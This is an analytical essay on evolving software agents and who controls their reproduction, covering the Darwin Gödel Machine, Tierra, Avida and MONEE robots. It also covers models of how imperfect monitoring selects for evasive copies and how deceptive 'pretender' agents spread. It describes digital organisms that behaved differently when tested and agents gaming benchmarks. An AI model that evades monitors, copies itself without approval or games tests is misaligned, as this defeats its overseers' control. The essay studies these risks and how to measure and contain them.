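The outcome is worse if deception takes effort away from useful work. The population then moves towards whichever mix of the two brings in the most computing time. An agent that gets 40 hours by being useful and 30 by deception beats one that gets 60 honestly, even though it is a third less useful. Deception in the model doesn't require intent. A habit of writing confident summaries of failed work would count if it brought in more computing time.

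Harris suggests allocating resources by automated, objective criteria, such as benchmark performance, so that agents gain nothing by misleading a human judge. Harris acknowledges that agents may still game the benchmark, as the agent in the hallucination study reportedly did. The proposal also works only for goals that can be tested automatically. Other goals require judgement, and a language model acting as judge might be as easy to mislead as a person.

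Maximum fitness may not prevent disasters either. Harris shows that expected usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest programs if the typical usefulness of programs changes smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. If one bad program could do unlimited harm, having almost all of the population close to maximum fitness wouldn't guarantee that result.

### What the model leaves out

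The model's results describe the very long run, and they don't include how many generations it takes to get there. The model also tracks shares of a population rather than individual agents, so it leaves out the possibility that bad luck wipes out a promising lineage while it is still rare. This can happen in a laboratory with 100 agents, where the locked copies would take over only if some of them survived the first few rounds.

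Harris notes that the model also leaves out communication, coalitions and strategic responses to other programs or to people. Its tree structure rules out merging two codebases, which programmers do all the time and agents could do too. A merger could combine a useful tool from one lineage with a deceptive behavior from another, without either lineage having to develop both.

Programs in the model also can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population's behavior. Existing systems already break this assumption. The meta agents of Zhang and colleagues can use the whole archive of earlier agents and their evaluations when they decide what to change.

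## How the four choices combine

You can't tell who controls reproduction from any one of the four choices, so the table lists all four for six systems. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine lets agents rewrite part of their own code, but its scheduler still picks parents by score. The robots in mEDEA don't rewrite any of their code, yet nobody picks which of their genomes spread.

| System | Who starts the copying | Does removal follow a ranking? | Do agents compete for finite resources? | Can agents rewrite what they pass on? |
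|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The scheduler | Yes, by score | Only through the score | No |
| Avida | Each program copies itself | No, a new copy overwrites another program | Yes, for space and for processor time, which the experimenter awards for tasks | No, but copying errors can alter the copying code |
| Tierra | Each program copies itself | No, mainly by age, and sooner after errors | Yes, for memory and processor time | Not deliberately, but parasites move code between programs |
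| mEDEA | Robots, by coming near each other | No, genomes expire at a fixed age and robots keep one at random | Yes, for places in 100 robots | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scheduler, favouring high scores | No, it discards only agents that can't run or edit code | Only through the score | Yes, except for the selection rule, the archive and the test |
| Spore.fun | The agent, once its token is worth $500,000 | No, agents that miss a deadline are meant to destroy themselves | Yes, for traders' money | No, the settings change at random and token holders vote on traits |

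### Which combinations leave the experimenter in charge

Only the genetic algorithm and the Darwin Gödel Machine are clearly under the experimenter's control. They differ on removal and rewriting, but in both, a scheduler makes every copy and picks parents by a score that people defined. As long as agents can't reach the scheduler or the test, the other choices matter much less. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine can keep low-scoring agents because a stored agent does nothing until the scheduler picks it.

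If agents copy themselves, the experimenter has to regain control later. She can rank every copy before it reproduces, which works almost as well as picking the parents. She can give each lineage a quota, but a quota doesn't favor lineages that solve more tasks. Or she can reward tasks with processor time, as Avida does, which gives her partial control over what spreads.

Taking the score away doesn't always hand control to the agents, because a population whose parents the scheduler picks at random simply drifts.

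Two settings can also have a larger effect together than separately. Suppose 100 agents copy themselves on a full server, making about 100 copies a round, and a change to the heritable code makes an agent copy 10 per cent faster. If the change appears by accident in one copy in 1,000, it turns up about once every ten rounds. Bad luck wipes out the lineages of about ten in 11 of these faster copiers, so the first successful one takes about 110 rounds to appear. If the agents can rewrite their own code and deliberately make the change in one copy in ten, the wait is about one round.

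### Is self-copying enough for natural selection?

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve to become humans' successors unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly makes itself more capable, could cause problems but "is not replication". Schmidgall and Hays make a similar distinction. They call selection artificial in evolutionary algorithms, where the program imposes birth and death on individuals, and natural among self-replicators.

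This suggests that agents undergo natural selection if they run their own copying and inherit differences in how well they copy, but not if they only edit themselves under an outside scheduler and score.

The first half of the rule is nearly right. Such agents meet Lewontin's conditions, so some kind of selection will act on them. But that selection is natural only if nobody sets a criterion for which copies survive to copy again. Livestock, for example, reproduce naturally but undergo artificial selection. Avida is a mixture, because its programs copy themselves but the experimenters set the bonuses that speed up copying.

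Natural selection can occur even if agents don't run their own copying code. Schmidgall and Hays's program made every copy of their game-playing agents, but the agents that survived longest still left the most copies.

The second half of the rule holds if agents can't edit the scheduler or the test. An agent then gets no extra copies by rewriting itself unless its score goes up. The exception is an agent that edits its copies carefully, since more of them will work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, whether copies work is partly the designers' own criterion, because they chose to discard children that can't edit code.

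The shift from artificial to natural selection depends on whether an agent can leave more descendants without raising its score. Running its own copying code is only one way to do that.

### Adding a score to robots that spread their own genomes

An experimenter can also add a score to agents that already spread by themselves. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) did this with mEDEA in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They wanted robots that survive without supervision and also do a job. They tested their method, MONEE, on 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles, 150 green pucks and 150 red ones. A robot collects a puck by driving over it, and the simulator immediately places a new one elsewhere.

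Each robot repeats this cycle:

1. It drives around for about 2,000 time steps, collecting pucks and counting each colour separately.
2. It stops and becomes an "egg" for 200 steps. Robots that pass close by send it their genomes along with their current puck counts.
3. The egg ranks the genomes by puck count and picks one, with a better chance for those ranked higher. A colour counts for more if the robots that sent genomes had collected little of it.
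4. The egg changes the chosen genome slightly, discards the others and starts driving again.

For comparison, Haasdijk and colleagues ran a version that differs only in step 3, where the egg picks a genome at random, as in mEDEA, instead of by rank. In both versions, genomes spread by meeting eggs and compete for places in 100 robots, and no robot can edit its own genome.

They ran each version 64 times, for a million time steps. With ranking, the robots collected few pucks for the first 100,000 steps, then improved rapidly and were still improving at the end. With random choice, the robots collected far fewer, and only by running into them. But the eggs received genomes at about the same rate in both versions, levelling off at around 40 per 1,000 steps, so adding the score changed what the robots did without making them worse at spreading their genomes.

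This was a fairly easy case, because a robot that drives around a lot finds both pucks and eggs. A further experiment put the arena in conflict with the score by slowing down any robot that collected both colours, to half speed if it had equal numbers of each, so these robots also reached fewer eggs. When the eggs scored robots by their total number of pucks, most populations ended up collecting almost only one colour. When the eggs gave extra weight to the scarcer colour, populations collected both in roughly equal amounts, except under a very strong speed penalty.

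### Measuring who is in control

Experimenters can measure control over reproduction only if they know which agent descends from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings.

With such records, she can check whether agents with higher scores leave more descendants. Haasdijk and colleagues did this for each period of 5,000 steps. They sorted the robots by whether they had offspring and by whether they were above or below the median number of pucks. They then used Fisher's exact test to calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. They did the same for distance driven. The association with distance strengthened first, and the one with pucks followed almost immediately. After about 200,000 steps, the association with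 pucks had the lower p-value.

Haasdijk and colleagues treat a low p-value as a sign of strong selection, but p-values also fall when there are more robots. Suppose 60 per cent of the robots above the median have offspring and 40 per cent of those below it do. The p-value is about 0.007 with 200 robots and less than one in a million with 800, although the association is equally strong. More robots complete their lives in 5,000 steps when lifetimes are shorter, which casts doubt on their finding that shorter lifetimes strengthened selection for collecting pucks.

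A correlation doesn't have this problem, but it can also be misleading. In the breeding laboratory, the correlation between an agent's score and its number of copies is only about 0.7, even though the ranking determines every birth. This is because the top twenty agents each get five copies, however much their scores differ, and the rest get none.

A better measure, though not an established one, would be the correlation between the number of copies the rule assigned to each agent and the number the agent actually left. In the current laboratory, this correlation is exactly 1. If ten agents outside the top 20 each found a way to make five copies of themselves, it would drop to about 0.76, and a third of the new agents would have bypassed the ranking.

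A strong correlation between score and number of offspring doesn't prove that the score is the cause. Haasdijk and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of pucks and distance, because robots that collect more pucks also travel further. Puck counts would probably correlate with offspring even in the version where the eggs didn't use them.

The experimenter can settle this by randomly reassigning each round's scores among the agents before the scheduler picks parents, so that an agent's own performance no longer affects its rank. Any lineage that still tends to grow must be doing so in some other way. This test is also a proposal, though the random-choice version of MONEE comes close to it. Removing the score in that version sharply reduced the number of pucks collected but hardly affected how well genomes spread.

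She would have to repeat the shuffle from the same starting population, because the result of a single trial depends heavily on luck. A lineage with 10 of the 100 places should still average 10 after a round with shuffled scores, but a single trial will typically be off by about 6. Averaging 36 trials reduces the typical error to about 1. If the lineage averaged 14 places over those trials, she should check whether it has a way to bypass the ranking.

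The shuffle would expose an agent that had edited the selection rule to favour its own lineage, but not one that cheats on the test, because the shuffle gives its inflated score to another agent. She would need a second test that the agents can't see to catch the cheating.

A third method compares the population with a "neutral shadow", a population in which reproduction is random. The method goes back to work by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard on evolutionary statistics. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains how it works in Ecolab, a model of interacting species. The program keeps a second set of population numbers for the shadow. Whenever the real numbers change, it applies the same changes to the shadow, but distributes them among the species at random. In the long run, each shadow species behaves like an average one. A real species accumulates "activity"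 whenever its numbers exceed those of its shadow.

The shadow also shows how much activity can come from luck. Some Ecolab studies had counted any species that passed an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. Comparison with the shadow raised the threshold to 50, because the real and shadow results were nearly the same between 10 and 50.

*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) uses a similar method for individual agents. The program records when each birth and death occurs in a simulated ecology, then reruns the simulation with births and deaths at the same times, but randomly picks which agents reproduce and which die. Population size is the same in both runs, so it can't explain differences in what evolves.

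Size does matter when the populations aren't matched in this way. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies evolving patterns in a simulated world, found more evolutionary activity in one version of the world than in another. When the researchers divided the activity by the total mass of the patterns in each version, the order reversed.

Neutral shadows detect selection but don't show who is doing it. A genetic algorithm and Tierra would both differ from their shadows. The coding laboratory would need the shadow to tell selection from luck, and the shuffle to measure how much of that selection goes through the score.

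### Darwinian spaces and domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, also think that a bare definition of natural selection is too broad. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that market competition already selects for selfish AI. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets those conditions too. They accuse him of starting from a definition that includes breeding and drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

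They turn to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including:

- how faithfully parents are copied
- whether only specialised parts reproduce, as with egg and sperm cells
- whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on accident

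Populations that score high on these dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. For example, most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without varying.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the paradigm case of natural selection. Developers borrow improvements from each other, so lineages become tangled. They also make large changes at once instead of accumulating small ones. Most importantly, intelligent agents direct the process by designing the variants and choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more consequential than the designing.

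They are right, but this means we can't reliably tell who controls a system from its place in the space. Much like Tierra, the old genetic algorithms made small random changes, copied accurately and passed code from parent to child. The two are close together on those dimensions, but people pick the parents in the genetic algorithms and not in Tierra. A language model's large, deliberate edits would make the Darwin Gödel Machine less Darwinian than either, without affecting who picks its parents.

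Their concept of domestication is more useful here because it refers directly to control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral when it regains control of its own reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Many dogs are meek because people killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich place current AI on the domesticated side because people decide which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself.

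They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AI in the same way. They also don't think that AI outside human control must evolve blindly, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. The experimenter would have lost control in either case.

One objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. But deception can start without a selfish aim, because in Harris's model any heritable habit that misleads an evaluator can spread if it gains the agent computing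 time.

### The dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to the ecosystem setting. But Boudry stresses that people still set its benchmarks, and adds that none of its agents reproduce autonomously. He quotes the AI model Claude, which compared the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria in a dish of antibiotics.

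One of the system's experiments supports him. The version that always used the latest working agent as the parent, whatever its score, hardly improved. That version also had no archive, so ignoring the score may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent with selection by score driving the improvement.

Müller and colleagues argue more convincingly that such systems could become harder to control over time. Breeders usually select for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour or the size of a corn cob, but developers will select AI for cognitive capacity, which could close the gap in ability that lets people control it. Boudry replies that chess computers far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than they used to be.

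The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for how well they edit code, and its selection rule is also code. Being good at programming could therefore help an agent copy itself or change that rule. Chess is a poor comparison because being good at chess doesn't help a program do either. Agents selected for programming may also get better at bypassing their permissions during a run, even if those permissions stay the same.

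The two sides also disagree about judging complex AI by its outward behaviour. Müller and colleagues think this may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that it carries some risk but says breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs without knowing anything about genes. That shows people can control reproduction without understanding what they breed, but not that their tests will find a rare fault. A breeder who misses a bad temper in one dog may get a dangerous litter, whereas a laboratory could copy a faulty agent thousands of times before the fault shows.

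Boudry also argues that a deployed language model can't deceive in the biological sense, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quotes Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". This may be true of an ordinary chatbot, but the Darwin Gödel Machine scores whole agents, and an agent that raises its score by deception is more likely to become a parent. People still control which agents the system copies, but the system has the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

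### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Both sides have so far assumed that somebody is running the process, but once a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and change the model. Müller and colleagues, in a passage Boudry quotes, say that users, hobbyists and competitors then shape which versions spread, and that this is "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters.

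Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central programme for their crops or dogs either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without thinking of them as breeding. He says an AI that somebody has selected to be addictive is like a cigarette, in that it can do harm but the harm comes from human intentions. He also argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type, just as dog breeders have produced many kinds of dog.

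The effect of different tastes depends on whether the breeders keep their stocks apart. Suppose many users copy agents from one shared pool. If half of them make 10 per cent more copies of agents that tell jokes and the other half make 10 per cent fewer, the two preferences cancel out. But if every user makes 2 per cent more copies of agents that flatter, flattering agents will grow from 1 per cent of the pool to half in about 230 rounds, even if no user set out to breed them. If each user instead kept a separate stock, joking agents would take over in half of the stocks and disappear from the rest, much as separate dog breeds formed.

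Published AI models are closer to the shared pool. Boudry and Friederich themselves say developers share AI improvements "promiscuously across lineages", which weakens the comparison with dog breeds.

Having many breeders also removes the veto that a single breeder has over copying. In the coding laboratory, an agent that the experimenter leaves off the list has no descendants. But if 100 people each have a copy of an agent and 99 of them delete it, the hundredth can still make as many copies as the hardware allows. Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, since each person has full control over their own machines. But if the agent turns out to be dangerous, none of them can stop it from reproducing on the others' machines.

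## What happens when control is only partly kept

Few limits on reproduction work every time. Suppose the coding agents can copy themselves without approval, and the experimenter runs a program, the sweeper, that searches for and deletes unapproved copies. It finds most of them. The copies it misses are the ones that leave descendants, so if they have inherited something that makes them hard to find, the sweeper will gradually become less effective.

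### The comparison with antibiotics

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". They compare such containment to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. When penicillin became available in the mid-1940s, it easily cured most infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, according to the National Academies, but bacteria have since evolved defences against all but the newest drugs. Müller and colleagues expect that any control of evolvable AI that is less than 100 per cent effective will likewise select for AI that evades it.

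They also say that this is the strongest selection pressure on the organism. In the laboratory, if the sweeper deletes 75 per cent of ordinary unapproved copies, a variant that it never finds has a fourfold advantage in every generation. If it deletes 99 per cent, the advantage is a hundredfold. Copying 10 per cent faster gives a much smaller advantage.

But the argument holds only if two things are true. First, differences in how well copies get past the limit must be heritable. If the sweeper misses copies only because it checks machines at random, the survivors' descendants will be no harder to find, and the sweeper will work as well in round 100 as in round 1.

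Second, there must be enough copies for an evasive variant to arise. A stricter limit gives such a variant a larger advantage, but it also leaves fewer copies in which one could appear. Bacteria are so numerous that this reduction offers little protection. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites a US guideline that treats fewer than one escapee per 100 million engineered cells as acceptably safe, and warns that this threshold may not be strict enough as people use such organisms on a larger scale. A batch of a trillion cells could contain almost 10,000 escapees and still meet the guideline. With a few dozen unapproved agents in a laboratory, there are far fewer chances for an evasive variant to arise.

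So "bound to" is too strong. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, but the disease died out before any variant got round the vaccine.

### Working out the risk

*The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) examines the same problem in diseases that jump from animals to people. Many of these diseases spread poorly among people at first. If each case infects fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak will die out unless the pathogen evolves to spread better first.

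This can be modelled as a branching process, in which each individual independently leaves a random number of successors. In the laboratory, let R be the average number of unapproved successors that each unapproved copy leaves once the sweeper has done its work. A single founder leaves R copies on average in the first generation, R² in the second and so on, which adds up to

R + R² + R³ + … = R / (1 − R)

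if R is below 1. At R = 0.9, one founder yields 9 further copies in expectation. At R = 0.5 it yields only 1.

Now suppose that one copy in 1,000 changes into a variant that the sweeper never finds and that averages two successors. Even this variant can die out through bad luck while it is rare. Its lineage ends only if the lineages of all its successors end. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the probability s that the lineage survives therefore satisfies

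s = 1 − e^(−2s),

which gives s ≈ 0.8. The chance that one founder leads to lasting spread is roughly the expected number of copies, times 1/1,000, times 0.8. That is about 0.7 per cent at R = 0.9 and 0.08 per cent at R = 0.5.

The next table assumes that ordinary copies would also average two successors if nobody deleted any. The last column shows how many separate founders are needed to make lasting spread more likely than not.

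| Successors the sweeper deletes | R | Further copies per founder | Chance of lasting spread per founder | Founders for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No limit | 80% | 1 |
| 45% | 1.1 | No limit | 18% | 4 |
| 55% | 0.9 | 9 | 0.7% | About 100 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08% | About 870 |

A sweeper that misses almost half of the copies therefore still cuts the risk from each founder more than a hundredfold, provided that it gets R below 1. Reducing R further is also worthwhile, because lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk by a factor of nine. Antia and colleagues make the converse point that an increase in R too small to cause an epidemic can still make it much more likely that an epidemic strain evolves.

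But the risks from separate founders add up. If one unapproved founder appears each week, the chance of lasting spread reaches 50% after about two years at R = 0.9 and almost 17 years at R = 0.5. The Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) reports a similar conclusion about bird flu. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues expected that containing a pandemic strain at its source would probably only delay a pandemic, because a strain that emerges once is likely to emerge again.

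The oral polio vaccine shows that a limit of this kind can fail. It contains a live, weakened virus that can pass from person to person. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that the virus's R is below 1 by design, but that the virus can evolve to spread more easily. Each vaccinated child in effect founds a new population of the virus, and a great many children have been vaccinated.

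### What could change these numbers

The calculation assumes that unapproved copies never run short of machines. That is reasonable while they are rare, and *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* makes the same assumption about the supply of people to infect. The calculation also assumes that successors are spread fairly evenly among copies. If a few copies produced most of the successors, more lineages would die out by chance. For example, if the number of successors per copy followed a geometric distribution, the variant would survive with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8.

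The number of changes needed matters much more. Suppose a copy has to change twice to get past the sweeper, and the first change alone makes no difference. The chance per founder then falls to about 1 in 16,000 at R = 0.9 and 1 in 1.25 million at R = 0.5, so the stricter limit is about 80 times safer instead of nine. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, modelled a wider range of evolutionary routes and patterns of contact between hosts. They found that the riskiest route and pattern depend on how well the pathogen spreads at the start.

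Partial control protects less if the agents can rewrite the code they pass on. If one copy in ten became the variant, the chance of lasting spread would be about 22 per cent per founder at R = 0.9 and 7 per cent at R = 0.5. The stricter limit would therefore cut the chance per founder only to about a third, and under either limit a few founders would be enough to make lasting spread as likely as not.

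### Harsher penalties can backfire

The sweeper in this calculation deletes only unapproved copies. A real sweeper would sometimes delete approved copies by mistake, which would weaken the incentive to follow the rules. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with a penalty π, the fraction of offspring an AI system loses when people judge it to be serving itself.

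Four heritable types compete in their model. A selfish type ignores what people want. A compliant type does what people want, and in the example it loses 10 per cent of its offspring as a result. A third type is selfish but appears compliant and loses 15 per cent, while a fourth reproduces outside human control and loses 20 per cent. The evaluator misjudges one in ten selfish and compliant agents, but it never penalises the other two types.

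Selection favours compliance only if the penalty π is between about 0.12 and 0.56. With a weaker penalty, selfish systems leave more offspring. With a stronger one, false accusations reduce compliant systems' offspring so much that pretenders leave more. A compliant system keeps (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1π) of its possible offspring, while a pretender always keeps 0.85. At π = 0.9, the compliant system keeps only about 0.82.

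Better evaluation solves the problem in this example. If the evaluator misjudged one in 20 instead of one in ten, compliance would grow fastest at every penalty above about 0.11. But this only works if pretending takes more resources than complying. If it took fewer, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing type, however accurate the evaluator was. As in Harris's model of deception, none of these systems needs to intend anything.

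Lo and Zhao assume that all four types already exist, so their model shows which type wins, but not how long that type takes to appear. A small laboratory might never produce a successful pretender, but one experiment with digital organisms did.

### Organisms that played dead

The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They could benefit in two ways, by performing tasks that sped up their copying or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study only the second, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe how he did it:

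1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant returned to the population.

Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas the normal environment varied them. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

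He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment.

More testing of the same kind would have caught many of these organisms, but not all. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and deleted it if it performed the task even once, an organism that performed the task half the time would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing. But an organism that performed it one time in ten would have had about a 35 per cent chance, so selection would have favoured performing the task less often.

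Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage as the experiment ran and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because it measured copying rates in the environment where he wanted to limit them, so the organisms could no longer pass by behaving differently in a test.

The story shows that very simple programs can evolve to defeat a test, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and give no figures for how many generations the organisms needed.

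A limit can fail even when a scheduler does all the copying. The same collection describes GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In one project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. The experimenters could change the scoring or forbid the behaviour, and every later generation would have to meet the new rule. Enforcing a new rule would be much harder with programs that had already spread to other people's computers.

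### How far computer viruses are a precedent

Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate self-copying AI would select for AI that is harder to eradicate. He also thinks somebody will probably release such a system one day, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders learn to recognise it long before it infects every computer, and attackers then produce another. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

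That record is good evidence that defenders can keep up with human attackers. It is weaker evidence that they can keep up with evolution, because people write the new versions, and even viruses that alter their own code were programmed to do so. Defenders have rarely faced a population that adapts to each new defence without a programmer's help.

The comparison also depends on speed. A variant that averages two successors grows from one copy to about a million in 20 generations. That gives defenders more than four months to respond if a generation takes a week, but less than a day if it takes an hour. Boudry thinks well-aligned AI would help to hunt down the rogue systems, which could make the defence faster too. He thinks a permanent defeat would require an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone to react.

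He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is more reassuring if AI needs people than if it doesn't. In another part of Lo and Zhao's model, shocks destroy AI systems and people restore some of them. If the systems can't recover without people, a shrinking human population leaves the AI population more exposed to shocks, and under the model's assumptions AI can't drive human numbers to zero. If the systems can restore themselves well enough to keep growing without people, human numbers may grow or collapse. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in their shocks, humans came out ahead in 52 per cent, but this isn't a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism.

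Boudry has a stronger objection to the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and colleagues use for a release of evolvable AI with worldwide consequences. He argues that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. In branching-process terms, a newly escaped agent would probably start with a low R and might need several changes before it could spread.

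Müller and colleagues reply that they meant a different similarity, which is that people already knew the routes by which animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them through stricter regulation before the pandemic. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The calculation gives some support to their case for acting early, because a sweeper that deletes 75 per cent of ordinary copies makes it unlikely that a founder will ever produce the variant but does not slow the variant once it exists.

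## What each safeguard costs

In the breeding laboratory, the safeguards that most affect which agents reproduce are among the easiest to add. A short program outside the agents can copy them, and a few file permissions can protect that program. Testing the agents takes far more effort, but the experimenter would run most of the tests even if she didn't care about control, because the agents wouldn't improve without scores.

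### Testing the agents

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and were tested on all 60 tasks, for a total of roughly $14,000. Most of the remaining money was presumably spent on longer tests of the strongest agents and on the edits themselves.

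The system's costs grew as it succeeded. One run, in which the first agent made every edit, cost only about $10,000, partly because it produced only about 26 working agents to test. Better agents also tended to cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which compares the Darwin Gödel Machine with a method in which agents share experience, also found that testing was the main cost. It puts a run of either method at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. The cost depends heavily on the language model. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

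Ranking can also be very cheap. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, the blogger Dmytro describes evolving a piece of code to run as fast as possible. The score was the number of processor cycles the code needed, which a computer can count with almost no extra work. The first 15 rounds made the code 68 times faster and cost $3. Another 30 rounds barely improved it, and the whole run cost $9.

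The experimenter can save money by testing less, but the agents then improve more slowly. In the laboratory described earlier, half of the variance in scores came from luck, about as much as a 50-task test would produce if agents solve half of the tasks. At SWE-bench prices, testing all 100 agents on 50 tasks each costs about $29,000 a round and raises the average score by 7 points. Testing them on 10 tasks each would cost about $5,800 and raise it by 4 points, while 200 tasks each would cost about $117,000 and raise it by 9.

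Short tests are therefore better value, at least until the edits cost more than the testing. Short tests also don't give the agents any control, because no lineage is more likely than another to get lucky results. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money by reserving its longer tests for the better agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which the program spends each step of its budget either testing an existing agent on one task or making a new one.

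Short tests are much worse at finding rare faults, the weakness that Müller and colleagues see in breeding AI. If an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test of 60 tasks has a 6 per cent chance of revealing it. The experimenter would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one task in 1,000. At SWE-bench prices, those tasks would cost $17,500 per agent, most of the price of a whole run.

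Some goals have no automatic test, so a person has to judge the agents. A judge who spends ten minutes on each of 100 agents needs about 17 hours, which costs only $1,000 at $60 an hour. The bigger drawback is that agents can get more copies by impressing the judge, which is why Harris prefers objective tests.

Deleting every agent below the cutoff can also remove agents whose descendants would have been better. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's prevents most of this loss and takes up little space, because it stores agents as program text.

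### Copying from outside

The scheduler itself costs almost nothing to run on a server. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it calculates one short formula for each agent in the archive, picks a parent and copies some files. Refusing to run a successor saves money, and Harris points out that people can make that choice, at least while they control the computers, even though they can't control which successors a program designs.

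The scheduler can waste time, however, because a round in the laboratory can't end until the slowest agent has finished its test. If each agent has its own machine, and the average agent takes one hour while the slowest takes five, the machines are idle 80 per cent of the time. A time limit shortens the wait, but any agent that needs longer fails. Zhang and colleagues set a strict limit for each execution, mainly to stop agents from using up resources.

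If the agents copied themselves, the experimenter could avoid this wait, but she would have to find and remove unwanted copies. She would still have to test the agents if she wanted them to get better at programming. So self-copying saves little for a laboratory with its own server.

A central scheduler is harder to use with scattered robots because it would need a radio link to every one. The robots in mEDEA pass genomes only to their neighbours, so they can evolve in places where no central computer can reach them. If robots have to produce new robots as well as new genomes, the scheduler would also need a factory.

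### A reproduction centre for robots

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) propose a factory of this kind as a safeguard. They worry that evolving robots could multiply until they use up energy and raw materials, or develop harmful ways of doing their job, such as dismantling houses for the stones. They also worry that robots could come to dominate people by making better decisions.

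Their main proposal is that robots should reproduce only in a central reproduction centre, or in a few such centres. The centre would:

- count the robots and limit how many it builds per day
- test newborn robots before releasing them
- contain a switch that stops all reproduction

They add that the centre could test a new robot's digital specification for safety before building the robot, and destroy the specification if it fails. This would save the cost of building an unsafe robot, but it would only catch faults that people can recognise in the specification.

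The daily limit prevents rapid growth. If ten robots and all their descendants each built one copy a day, there would be more than ten billion robots after 30 days, assuming that nothing ran out. A centre that builds ten a day would add only 300. But the limit doesn't determine which robots reproduce, and the newborn test only separates robots that pass from those that fail, so the centre also needs to rank the robots that pass if people want to choose among them.

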